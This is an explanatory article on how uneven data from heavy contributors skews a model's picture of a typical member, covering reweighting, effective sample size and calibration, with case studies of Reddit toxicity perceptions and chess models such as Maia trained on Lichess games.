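# How over-represented individuals distort a model's picture of a typical member, and what subgroup weights can correct

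## What a model learns from uneven data, and what weights do

People often use statistical models to judge what is normal. A clinic compares a patient's lung capacity with the value a model predicts for someone of the same age and height. A political scientist asks a language model how an ordinary citizen would answer a survey question. Both models are fitted to records (rows of data, such as a measurement, a comment or an answer), and their predictions serve as baselines, or standards for what a typical member of a population does or is. A member is one individual, such as a patient, a player or a citizen. The target population is the one the baseline should describe, with its true mix of groups.

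Members of a population seldom supply equal numbers of records. A few users write most of a forum's comments, and some groups appear in medical or survey data far more often than their share of the population warrants. Ordinary fitting methods count each record equally, so the fitted average leans towards the people who supplied the most. Survey statisticians have long corrected for this with weights, which are multipliers that raise the influence of scarce records and lower that of plentiful ones, and machine learning researchers now use them too. Whether weights work depends on a few conditions, most of which can be seen in a very small example.

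### The average inside the model

In a hypothetical forum, a hundred members answer yes-or-no questions in their comments. Ten heavy posters write 91 comments each and say "yes" 80% of the time. Ninety light posters write one comment each and say "yes" 20% of the time. Of the 1,000 comments, 910 come from the heavy posters. On average, 746 of all the comments are "yes" answers, 728 from the heavy posters and 18 from the light ones.

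Most models of behaviour are fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed records most probable. Suppose the model has a single parameter $q$, the probability of "yes". The log-likelihood of the comments is $746 \log q + 254 \log(1-q)$, which peaks at $q = 0.746$, so the model learns 74.6%. This is the record-weighted average, which counts each record once. Counting each member once instead gives the member-weighted average, $0.1 \times 80\% + 0.9 \times 20\% = 26\%$.

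With an input $x$ (the question, the hour, the thread) the general result is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_i p(i \mid x)\, p_i(y \mid x).$$

Here $p_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that member $i$ gives answer $y$ to input $x$, and $p(i \mid x)$ is the share of the records with input $x$ that member $i$ wrote. A weighted average of distributions is called a mixture. By the law of total probability, the mixture above is the distribution of answers in the records for each $x$. The expected loss is the cross-entropy between that distribution and the model's prediction, which is smallest when the two are equal. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the special case in which every source labels inputs equally often, so each gets the same weight. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights vary with the input, since a lawyer is more likely than other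 people to comment on a question of law. Both results assume unlimited data, and the exact match requires a model that can represent any distribution.

Adding an input to $x$ can change whose behaviour a prediction describes, which is easy to overlook. Suppose half of the heavy posters' comments arrive at night, when no light poster is awake. A model with the hour among its inputs will predict 80% at night, when only heavy posters are commenting, and 70.1% by day, when both groups are.

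The distortion is the record-weighted average minus the member-weighted average. For any collection of members, it equals the covariance between how much members write and how often they say "yes", divided by the mean number of records per member. With two groups, this reduces to the error in one group's share times the difference between the groups' "yes" rates, which here is $(0.91 - 0.10) \times (80 - 20) = 48.6$ percentage points. If either factor is zero, there is no distortion. For example, if the heavy posters said "yes" 20% of the time like everybody else, their 91 comments each would not distort the average. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) has a parallel result for a model's error, which changes with group shares only to the extent that the groups' error rates differ.

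The 74.6% figure is the right forecast for the next comment on the forum, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about the forum's members.

### Four meanings of "typical"

Even with every member counted once, "typical" can mean at least four things, and they come apart in the forum.

| Meaning | Each comment counts once | Each member counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate of "yes" | 74.6% | 26% |
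| Median rate of "yes" | 80% | 20% |
| Most probable answer | "yes" | "no" |
| Behaviour of a random draw | 80% with chance 0.91, otherwise 20% | 80% with chance 0.10, otherwise 20% |

The mean is 26%, but every member is at either 80% or 20%. The median is 20%, which is probably the better number for most everyday uses of "a typical user".

Taking only the most probable answer discards the probabilities. A program that does this will say "yes" every time if it learned a 74.6% chance of "yes", and "no" every time if it learned 26%, though no member behaves either way. Lowering a language model's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the output favours the likeliest options, raises the same issue. Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature output amounts to a majority vote among the sources. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on text from simulated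 experts, each of whom had only part of an invented set of facts right. With 100 experts who were each right about a fifth of the facts, the model's most probable answer was correct more than 80% of the time. At temperature 1, where the model answers in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, accuracy stayed near that of the individual experts. The experts' errors were independent, so their wrong answers tended to differ while their correct answers matched. The higher accuracy is useful to someone who wants right answers, but it is a gross overestimate as a baseline for what one expert knows. Each record counts as a vote, so in the forum ten people outvote ninety.

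Simulating a random member means drawing a member first and then generating that member's answers. A single answer is "yes" 26% of the time, the same as the mean. But five answers in a row are all "yes" 3.3% of the time, because the member drawn is sometimes a heavy poster, compared with 0.12% for five independent draws from the 26% average. The real forum has two camps, but simulating a hundred members from its average, even the correctly weighted average, makes them all near-identical moderates.

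### The reweighting formula and its assumptions

Reweighting multiplies each record's contribution to the fit by

$$w_g = \frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the target population}}{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the data}}.$$

Heavy posters make up 10% of members and 91% of comments, so each of their comments gets a weight of $0.10/0.91 \approx 0.11$. Light posters make up 90% of members and 9% of comments, so each of theirs gets a weight of $0.90/0.09 = 10$. The 728 "yes" comments from heavy posters now count as 80, and the 18 from light posters count as 180. The weighted total is 260 out of 1,000, so the model learns a "yes" rate of 26%.

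In survey practice, the basic weight is the inverse of a unit's probability of entering the sample (Haziza and Beaumont, *Construction of Weights in Surveys*). Similarly, an analyst who knows who wrote each comment could weight each comment by one over the number of comments its author wrote, which gives 1/91 and 1. These weights produce the same average as 0.11 and 10 because they are in the same ratio. In machine learning, the method is called importance weighting. The usual reference is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, where the weight is the density of an input in the population divided by its density in the data.

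The formula depends on four assumptions. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) state most of them explicitly in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, for a model trained on one mix of groups and used on another.

Weights can correct the average only if the analyst knows which group each record belongs to, and the groups separate heavy posters from everyone else. If the forum's data recorded only each author's age, and heavy posters were spread evenly across ages, weighting by age would leave the average at 74.6%.

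The analyst must also know the target shares, because an error in them makes the result wrong. For example, an analyst who believed that heavy posters were 20% of the members would get 32% instead of 26%.

Every group in the target has to appear in the data. Imagine that the forum also has a hundred silent readers. They have no comments to multiply, and the formula would divide by zero. Their rate of "yes" could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the true average over all two hundred people could lie anywhere between 13% and 63%, and no weight on the existing comments narrows that range. In the general theory this condition appears as a requirement that the target distribution put no probability where the data have none, as Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) explain in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*

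Finally, behaviour within a group must be the same in the data as in the target. The ninety light comments must reflect how light posters answer in general. If the people on record differ from the rest of their group in what is being studied, the problem is called within-group selection. Weights failed to correct it in some very large vaccine surveys. This is the hardest of the four conditions to check because the records that would expose a failure are missing.

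### What weights cost

After weighting, the forum's estimate rests mostly on ninety comments. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple measure of the loss. Let $y_j$ be the answer in record $j$ and $w_j$ its weight, so that the weighted average is $\sum w_j y_j / \sum w_j$. If the records are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of that average is

$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{\sum w_j^2}{(\sum w_j)^2}.$$

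A plain average of $n$ records has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Equating the two and solving for $n$ gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would be as precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w_j)^2}{\sum w_j^2}.$$

Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the effective sample size, as *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) notes. In the forum, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to $910 \times 0.11^2 + 90 \times 10^2 \approx 11 + 9{,}000 = 9{,}011$, so $n_{\text{eff}} = 1{,}000{,}000 / 9{,}011 \approx 111$. Survey software such as *weightflow* (2026) reports this loss as a design effect, which is the actual sample size divided by the effective one. Here it is about 9.

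Nearly all of the 9,011 comes from the light posters, so only more light posters would raise the effective sample size substantially. Unlimited further comments from the heavy posters would raise it only from 110.98 to 111.11.

Weighting is clearly worthwhile in the forum, because it removes an error of 48.6 points while raising the standard error from about 1.3 points to 3.8. Kish's number alone can't show this, because it measures variance and leaves out the bias that the weights exist to remove. Little and Vartivarian make this point in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, and add that the formula approximates the variance well only when the groups are weakly related to the outcome. The documentation of *balance* (2023), a Python package for weighting samples, likewise lists as an assumption that the weights and outcome are uncorrelated, but in the forum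 they are correlated. A fairer comparison there is with answers from members drawn at random, one answer each. The weighted comments are about as precise as 133 such answers, somewhat more than Kish's 111.

The assumption that comments are independent can also fail, but in the opposite direction. If heavy posters differ among themselves, 91 comments from one person are not 91 separate pieces of evidence about heavy posters. With a correlation of 0.1 between comments by the same author, the 910 comments would be worth only 91 independent ones. This hardly affects the weighted average, since heavy posters now count for a tenth of it, but the unweighted average would look far more precise than it is.

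If full weighting makes the variance too high, analysts can apply only part of the correction. Shimodaira proposed raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes as a way to stabilise the fit. With a power of one half, the forum's effective sample size triples to 344, but the estimate moves to 50.9%, too much bias to justify the gain. Asiaee and Aryan derive a rule for choosing the compromise. The best share to give a group lies between its target share and its share in the data, closer to the target when the groups differ a lot, and closer to the data when they are similar or one of them is small. Applied to the squared error of the forum's average, the same reasoning gives the heavy posters 10.4% of the weight, which is almost the full correction. If the two groups differed by two points instead of sixty,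 the heavy posters would get about 77%.

Their experiments show that full correction can be worse than none. In one, a model predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Women were 1% of the training data and half of the test data. A training set of 500 records therefore had about five women, too few to represent half a population at any weight. Over 20 runs, full weights gave an average log loss (a penalty on the predicted probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.427. Unweighted data gave 0.409, and the compromise gave 0.407, which is barely better than no weighting.

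### When weights change nothing, and when they matter

If the forum model also receives a flag showing whether each comment came from a heavy or a light poster, it fits a separate probability for each group. It learns 80% for heavy posters and 20% for light posters. Subgroup weights multiply the log-likelihood of every heavy poster's comment by one constant and that of every light poster's comment by another. This doesn't change which probability maximizes each group's likelihood, so the weighted and unweighted fits are the same.

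Tian (2024) gives the general argument in *Lecture 3*. Suppose some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution of answers for every input. At each input, that setting has an expected log-likelihood at least as high as any other setting, and the difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between distributions that is never negative. No other setting can therefore do better under any weighting of the inputs. This is one half of Shimodaira's result, which is that uniform weights are best in the limit of large samples when the model is correctly specified. When no setting of the model fits the truth, the density ratio is the best weight in that limit. For moderate samples, the best choice lies between the two.

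A baseline requires a single figure for the whole forum. Even if a model has learned the 80% and 20% correctly, averaging its predictions over the comments gives 74.6% again. The target shares have to be applied after the fit, as $0.1 \times 80\% + 0.9 \times 20\% = 26\%$. Weighting is still necessary with the flag, but it happens at a later step.

Weights affect the fit when the group is hidden, as in the original one-parameter model, which learns 74.6% without them and 26% with them. They also matter when the model has the flag but is too simple to use it fully. Suppose a score rises by 1 with each unit of an input among heavy posters and falls by 1 among light posters, and the model gives each group its own level but both groups the same slope. If the input varies equally within both groups, unweighted least squares averages the two slopes by each group's share of the records, which gives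 $0.91 - 0.09 = +0.82$. Adding weights reverses the sign, giving $0.10 - 0.90 = -0.80$, but neither result is the correct slope for either group.

Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) prove a result of this form in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, for robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. A simple linear policy learns the average of the demonstrated behaviours, each weighted by its share of the data. For flexible policies they prove a looser bound, in which the error on a behaviour with share $\rho$ of the data can be up to $1/\rho$ times the overall training loss, or about eleven times at the light posters' share of 9%. They then trained a simulated robot arm on 63 demonstrations of picking up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. When they cut one position from 21 demonstrations to 9 and raised the other two to 27, success at the scarce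 position fell significantly, whichever position it was. The robot's cameras showed where the block lay, so with endless data and a flexible enough network, weights should have been unnecessary. The "nothing changes" result holds in that limit, but real datasets can be far from it. With 63 demonstrations, giving each behaviour equal weight improved the success rate.

Flexibility alone is no guarantee even in the limit. Gogolashvili and colleagues analyse kernel ridge regression, a family that runs from straight lines to very flexible curves, and show that the fit converges to the best available approximation of the truth under whatever weighting the analyst used. If the truth lies within the family, every weighting leads to it. If the truth has, say, a jump that the family's smooth curves cannot reproduce, different weightings lead to different curves. (Large neural networks, such as image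 classifiers, bring a complication of their own, since long training can wash out the effect of weights.)

This assumes that the data over-represent certain inputs but don't distort the answers given each input. If people are over-represented because of their answer, as when those who would say "yes" are more likely to comment, the relation between input and answer changes too. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) simulates both situations. When only the inputs shifted, a well-specified model did as well without weights as with them. When the distribution of outcomes shifted, leaving out the weights raised the error for both simple and flexible models.

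### Calibration and accuracy

A baseline that predicts probabilities can be judged separately on calibration and accuracy. It is calibrated if, among the cases it gives probability $p$, a share $p$ are positive. Its accuracy is how close its individual predictions come to the outcomes, measured by a stated error rate or loss.

Take two groups of equal size. The base rate, the share of a group in which the outcome occurs, is 30% in group A and 50% in group B. A model that predicts 40% for everyone is perfectly calibrated overall, since 40% of all cases are positive. Within the groups it is wrong by ten points each way. Subgroup calibration requires the match inside each group, and a model that predicts 30% for A and 50% for B has it. (Multicalibration extends the demand to a large collection of groups that may overlap.)

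This lowers the average squared error from 0.24 to 0.23 but doesn't change the rate of wrong yes-or-no decisions. Predicting "no" for everyone is wrong in 40% of cases, and no rule based on the 30% and 50% predictions does better. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, stays at 50%, in group B. Conversely, a model that gives 90% to every case that turns out positive and 10% to every other case makes no wrong decisions at a cut-off of one half, but it is miscalibrated because all of its 90% cases turn out positive.

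Group shares matter once the model is used outside its training data. If A makes up 90% of the target population, the overall base rate there is 32%, so the constant prediction of 40% is no longer calibrated even overall. The separate predictions of 30% for A and 50% for B remain calibrated under any mix of the two groups, provided that behaviour within each group stays the same. Reweighting the one-number model moves its prediction to 32%, which restores overall calibration. This reduces the error for group A from ten points to two but increases it for group B from ten to eighteen. Weights that depend on both outcome and group can shift the predicted probabilities even in a model that includes group membership as an input, as *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) shows for logistic regression.

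## Reddit users: who posts the toxic comments

People also form a picture of the typical user from records, namely the posts they happen to read. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,090 Americans in three studies and asked most of them to guess what share of accounts on Reddit, a large discussion site, had posted a severely toxic comment during an 18-month period. The average guess was 41%, but the figure in the data was 3.1%.

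In *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) analyzed about 1.7 billion English-language comments from January 2020 to June 2021. They scored each comment with Google's Perspective API, a program that rates text from 0 to 1 for various kinds of abuse, and flagged every account with at least one comment above 0.9 for severe toxicity. The 929,000 flagged accounts were 3.1% of all accounts that commented. These accounts wrote 559 million comments, or 33.3% of the total, and fewer than 3% of their comments were toxic.

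### Counting comments and counting accounts

In study 1, 295 participants read a description of this method and then guessed what share of all content came from the flagged accounts and what share of all accounts were flagged. They guessed about 38% for both. The first guess was close to the true 33.3%, but the second was more than twelve times the true share.

Both true figures are averages of the same yes-or-no trait, whether the author had posted a toxic comment at any point in the period. The average is 33.3% when weighted by record and 3.1% when weighted by member. Participants' guess about accounts was fairly close to the true figure for comments, much as 74.6% was right for the invented forum's next comment but wrong for its members. Lee and colleagues interpret the result in roughly this way, as people mistaking a very vocal minority for a large group. The group averages make the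 confusion look more complete than it was, though. Each participant's guess for the content share was on average 2.6 times their guess for the account share, compared with a true ratio of about 11, so at least some people expected toxic accounts to post more than others.

Statisticians call the underlying mechanism size-biased sampling: the chance of drawing something is proportional to its size. The standard example is the class-size paradox. Suppose a college has 200 students who take one class each, in nine seminars of 10 and one lecture course of 110. The average class has 20 students. But if every student reports the size of their own class, 110 of them say 110 and 90 of them say 10, so the average report is 65. All the students are right about their own class, but the lecture course gets 110 votes and each seminar gets 10. In general, if class sizes $n$ have mean $\mu$ and variance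 $\sigma^2$, the average that students report is

$$\frac{E[n^2]}{E[n]} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

which here is $20 + 900/20 = 65$. It exceeds the true mean unless all classes are the same size.

On Reddit, comments correspond to students and accounts to classes. Flagged accounts averaged about 600 comments each, more than 15 times the average of about 39 for other accounts, so the 3.1% of accounts that were flagged posted 33.3% of comments.

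The friendship paradox is the same effect in a network. On average, people's friends have more friends than they do, because someone with many friends appears on many people's lists. If one person knows three others who don't know each other, the four have an average of 1.5 friends, but the friends on their lists have an average of 2. Kumar and colleagues built a network by linking accounts that replied to each other. Flagged accounts made up 4% of the network but almost 30% of an average unflagged account's connections.

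Some of this gap follows from the definition, which flags an account for a single toxic comment and so gives heavy users more chances to be flagged. About one comment in a thousand scored above 0.9. If every comment on the site carried that risk, an account with 600 comments would have a 45% chance of a flag and an account with 39 would have a 4% chance. Kumar and colleagues report almost no correlation (0.01) between posting volume and toxic behaviour, and conclude that toxicity isn't simply a product of heavy use. Even if that is right, this definition will still flag heavy users more often.

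### What a reader can see

It is less clear that the participants' guesses came from size-biased sampling. Reddit readers see individual comments, only 0.8% of which were toxic. A harmless comment gives no hint that its author has also posted toxic ones, so no reader could pick up the 33.3% figure just by reading. Lee and colleagues suggest that people see roughly the expected volume of toxic content but attribute it to too many users. But the 33.3% covers everything the flagged accounts wrote, nearly all of it harmless. The time participants spent on Reddit also didn't predict how accurate they were, which is odd if their guesses came from reading it.

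Study 2 tested whether participants overestimated the share of accounts that post toxic comments because they counted more comments as toxic than the software did. It asked 185 new participants to sort 20 real comments, half of them above the toxicity threshold, by whether they thought the software would classify them as toxic. Their average sensitivity score ($d'$, the distance in standard deviations between a person's responses to the two kinds of comment) was 2.45, which corresponds to about 89% correct, and they did not favour either answer. The same participants still guessed that 45% of accounts had posted toxic content, and all but eight guessed too high.

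This makes a simple misunderstanding of the definition unlikely. However, half of the test comments were toxic, compared with 0.8% of comments on Reddit. At Reddit's rate, if a reader wrongly judges 11% of harmless comments to be toxic, over 90% of the comments they judge toxic will be false alarms. Such a reader could do well in study 2 and still overestimate how much of the site's content is toxic. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether people make as many errors when browsing as they did in the test.

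### Where to draw the line

The size of the error depends heavily on the threshold. Lee and colleagues recounted the accounts in the Reddit data at five thresholds and compared each result with the average guess of 41.5%.

| Score a comment must reach | Accounts with at least one such comment | Average guess divided by true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% | 13.4 |
| 0.8 | 13.9% | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 20.6% | 2.0 |
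| 0.6 | 29.4% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 33.1% | 1.3 |

People overestimated at every threshold, as Lee and colleagues stress, but "thirteen times too high" and "a quarter too high" are very different findings.

Neither end of the table is a good count of people who post toxic comments. The strict threshold misses most of them. Kumar and colleagues chose it to avoid false alarms, after checking the software against 16,000 Reddit comments, each rated by five people. The raters considered three quarters of the comments it flagged to be at least moderately toxic. But the paper's reported accuracy figures imply that it found only about 1% of all such comments.

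The loose threshold counts too many accounts. When Kumar and colleagues read a sample of comments that scored above 0.5 from accounts with nothing above 0.9, they judged only 19% to be toxic. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 adds another 30% of all accounts. If each of those had just one such comment, fewer than 6 of the 30 percentage points would be accounts that had posted a toxic comment, bringing the total to around 9%. The true share could be higher, since many accounts will have had several such comments and some toxic comments score below 0.5. It is probably well above 3.1% and below what participants guessed.

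The threshold also affects the claim that a small group produces the toxic content. Kumar and colleagues counted comments above 0.8 as toxic only if they came from an account with another comment above 0.9, so by definition 3.1% of accounts wrote all 14 million toxic comments. Within that group, the toxic comments were not very concentrated. Accounts with a handful of toxic comments each made up 71% of the group and wrote 71% of its toxic comments.

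### Guesses that drift to the middle

A rival explanation is that people overestimate nearly every small share, including shares of groups that have nothing to do with social media. In a YouGov poll, Americans guessed that 30% of adults are gay or lesbian, when the true figure is 3%, and that 21% are transgender, when it is 0.6%. They also guessed that 30% of the country's people live in New York City, when 3% do, according to Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are*.

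Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, explain this as a sensible response to uncertainty. Someone unsure of a number mixes what they know with what they would expect of any group, and the mixing happens on the scale of log-odds. If $p$ is the true share and $\hat{p}$ the guess, then

$$\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = \gamma \log\frac{p}{1-p} + (1-\gamma)\log\delta.$$

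Here $\delta$ is the odds the person would expect for an unknown group, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on what they know about this group. Even someone with unbiased information would guess too high for small groups and too low for large ones. In a poll from 14 countries, accounting for this tendency cut the typical error from 17 percentage points to 6. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found the same errors for unpolitical groups, such as people who own a washing machine.

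With an expected share of 50% ($\delta = 1$) and $\gamma = 1/4$, the formula gives 30% for a true share of 3% and 22% for 0.6%, very close to the YouGov guesses. For the true share of 3.1% on Reddit, it also gives 30%, while participants in study 1 guessed 38%. The pull towards the middle could therefore account for about three quarters of their error, even if none of them had read a comment. Their good guess about content is also less impressive, because the true share of content was 33.3%, already fairly near the middle, where the pull causes little error.

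Lee and colleagues also asked about false news on Facebook, where 8.5% of users had shared any and fewer than 0.5% had shared ten or more articles. With the same settings, the formula predicts guesses of 36% and 21%, but participants guessed 47% and 37%. The guesses about harmful behaviour are all 8 to 16 points higher than the formula predicts. The settings come from a different survey, so the size of the gap is only approximate, but its direction is consistent.

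One possible explanation for the remainder is that rare and striking things are easier to remember. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply to Guay and colleagues with experiments in which people saw sets of faces and estimated how many were Black. When the true share was 45%, the average estimate was above 50%. Adjusting a guess towards an expected share of at most 50% can't raise it above 50%. They accept that both processes contribute. Insults are probably at least as memorable as faces, so the same could well apply to Reddit.

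Size-biased sampling could also explain some of the remainder. Researchers could test this by showing people invented forums with the same share of toxic accounts but varying how much those accounts post. If the explanation is right, people's guesses of that share should rise with the volume. Lee and colleagues' three studies did not vary posting volume, and on their evidence the pull towards the middle looks like the larger cause.

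### Telling people the true figure

The error may affect how people see each other. In study 3, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 611 participants to two groups. One group made the Reddit guesses, then read the true figures and a statement that most people never share toxic content online. The other read about the history of Reddit. The first group reported better moods, saw somewhat less moral decline in the country, and were less likely to underestimate how many other Americans want less harmful content online. The groups did not differ in cynicism about people or general trust.

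The experiment compared good news about fellow citizens with neutral facts about a company, so the better mood is not surprising, and it doesn't show that correcting the number caused the improvement. The lack of change in trust and cynicism fits a larger experiment from 2025, in which YouGov asked 3,906 Americans to estimate the sizes of groups such as transgender people and gun owners. Showing them the true sizes barely changed their views on related policies.

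### The members who post nothing

Opinions are harder to correct for than toxic comments. Political posting is very concentrated. In a Pew poll from just before the 2020 US election, reported by AEI, a Washington think tank, 70% of American social media users said they never or rarely posted about political and social issues, while 9% said they did so all the time. *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Oswald, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on the gap between producing and consuming content, describes that gap as consistent across platforms, periods and cultures. It warns that researchers who study posts are as likely to misjudge public opinion as ordinary users are.

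*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) describes an experiment in which 520 Reddit users joined six new private communities, discussed 20 political issues over four weeks, and answered surveys throughout. Of these users, 189 never wrote a comment. The other 331 averaged about 18 comments each, with a standard deviation of 19 and a maximum of 114. By the class-size formula, the author of a randomly chosen comment wrote about 38 on average, more than twice the average for those who commented and more than three times the average for all members. Participation is probably more uneven in ordinary forums, because the researchers paid members of two communities for each day they commented, which made participation more even.

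Members who found the discussions toxic were more likely to stay silent, but those who did comment wrote more than other commenters. Men and people with a strong interest in politics also wrote more. An average over the comments therefore gives more weight to people who tolerate hostility, or perhaps enjoy it.

Counting each member once removes the part of the distortion that comes from some members posting more than others. In Kumar and colleagues' data, this turns 33.3% into 3.1%, and the correction is exact because every comment carries its author's name. Silent accounts have posted nothing toxic, so including them would only push the share below 3.1%. But weights cannot recover silent members' political opinions. Oswald and colleagues know something about their 189 silent members only because they surveyed people before the discussions began.

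As a remedy for ordinary users, the preprint proposes that platforms show how many people viewed a post alongside how many shared it, according to the summary in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025). Readers would then know how large the silent audience is, but not what it thinks.

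## Chess programs trained to play like an average player

Lichess, a free chess site with more than a billion games, stores every move its members play, whereas Reddit has no record of its silent members' opinions. Lichess also gives each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. In 2020 the mean rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three quarters of the time. Even with data this complete, a model can predict a population's moves well and still not play like any of its members.

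### Maia

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine neural networks, together called Maia, that predict which move a human will play. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games in which both players' ratings fell in the same 100-point band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Maia takes the position and the last few moves and outputs the move to which it gives the highest probability, without the search through possible continuations that ordinary chess engines use to find the best move.

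The measure of success was move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which the network chose the human's move. Each band had a test set of about 500,000 positions from 10,000 games. The networks' best scores ranged from 51% to 53%. Stockfish, a leading engine, matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. Each Maia network was most accurate for players at or slightly above its own band and less accurate for players further from that band. Weakened versions of Stockfish, by contrast, all predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves.

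By this measure, Maia models each band well, but each version plays better than the players it learned from. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by its developers Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, compares playing Maia 1100 to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

### How the likeliest move becomes a vote

Zhang and colleagues give the theory behind the committee. For $k$ players who all face the same positions equally often, the best-fitting model $\bar f$ is the equally weighted mixture of their move distributions. Let $R(f)$ be the average quality of the moves that a player or model $f$ makes. If the program samples its moves, playing each with the probability the model gives it, then

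$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

A program can play better than the best player if it always chooses the most probable move. It can't do this by sampling moves, because sampled moves are, on average, exactly as good as the average player's.

Suppose a position has one good move and six tempting mistakes. Every player plays the good move 40% of the time and a favourite mistake the other 60%, and each mistake is the favourite of equally many players. Averaged over all players, the good move has a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. A program that always plays the most probable move will therefore play the good one every time, even though every player's most frequent move is a mistake.

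Lowering the temperature gradually moves the program towards this vote. In the usual scheme, a temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The program plays the good move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 73% at one half and 98% at one quarter.

The improvement depends on the errors being scattered. If all the players had the same favourite mistake, the program would give it 60% of the probability and play it every time, doing worse than any of them. Real games contain both scattered and shared errors. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) shows a position in which the networks for 1100 to 1400 all choose the same tempting but wrong pawn move, while those for 1500 and above choose the right one. When a human makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts that exact move about a quarter of the time, so in those positions Maia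 plays the blunder too. Since each Maia still plays above its rating band, the scattered errors probably matter more overall.

Zhang and colleagues prove that scattered errors also disappear when they come from a single player who knows the best move but sometimes picks a move at random. A perfect model of that player, set to choose the most probable move, would never make a mistake, because it would in effect take a vote among the player's choices on different days.

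### Models that outplay their training data

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on Lichess games from 2023. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models received the games as text, without the board or the ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths.

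At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

The advantage came mostly from a small number of positions. In 100 games played by the first model, the researchers compared its near-zero-temperature moves with moves sampled at temperature 1 in the same positions. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, which a vote among several players can avoid if the others don't make the same mistake.

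Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. As evidence, they measured the entropy of players' choices in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Entropy is higher when choices are more evenly spread, and it fell as the rating cap rose.

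This evidence is fairly weak. Positions that common come mostly from openings and endgames, and in an opening players may disagree because several moves are equally good. Another possible explanation is that models of this size cannot play much above 1500 without the board position as input, since none of the three did. Maia 1900 does get the board position, and its developers report that it plays above its band too.

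When players' ratings are capped at 1500, their average rating is below 1500, so a model that plays at exactly 1500 already overstates the typical player's skill. Checking whether the model beats the best player is therefore a stricter test than necessary for a baseline.

### Why weights cannot remove the vote

As in the forum, frequent players supply more of a chess archive's records. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that each player is equally likely to be drawn, but Maia's training sets are random samples of games. The per-member weights that corrected the forum's average would also give each chess player equal influence.

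Committee play, in which a program always chooses the most probable move, is a separate distortion that subgroup weights don't remove. Suppose that a tenth of the players supply half of the games and find the good move 60% of the time, while everyone else finds it 40% of the time. The average is 50% when weighted by games and 42% when weighted by players, so weights correct an error of eight percentage points. But the good move is the most probable one in either case, so the program finds it 100% of the time. Other weights could change which move is most probable, but the program would still play that move every time.

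The limit on sampled moves depends on the uniform draw. Players choose their openings, so most records of an opening come from people who play it often. Suppose two players each find the good move 80% of the time in their own favourite opening and 20% of the time in the other's, for an average of 50%. If each supplies 90% of the records of their favourite, the model learns a rate of $0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 74\%$ in both openings, which is better than either player's average. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model of two sources can beat both in this way only if each source tends to supply more of the data where it is the better one. To correct this, the weights would have to equalize the two players within each opening. Weighting by each player's total number of games would not help, because the totals are equal.

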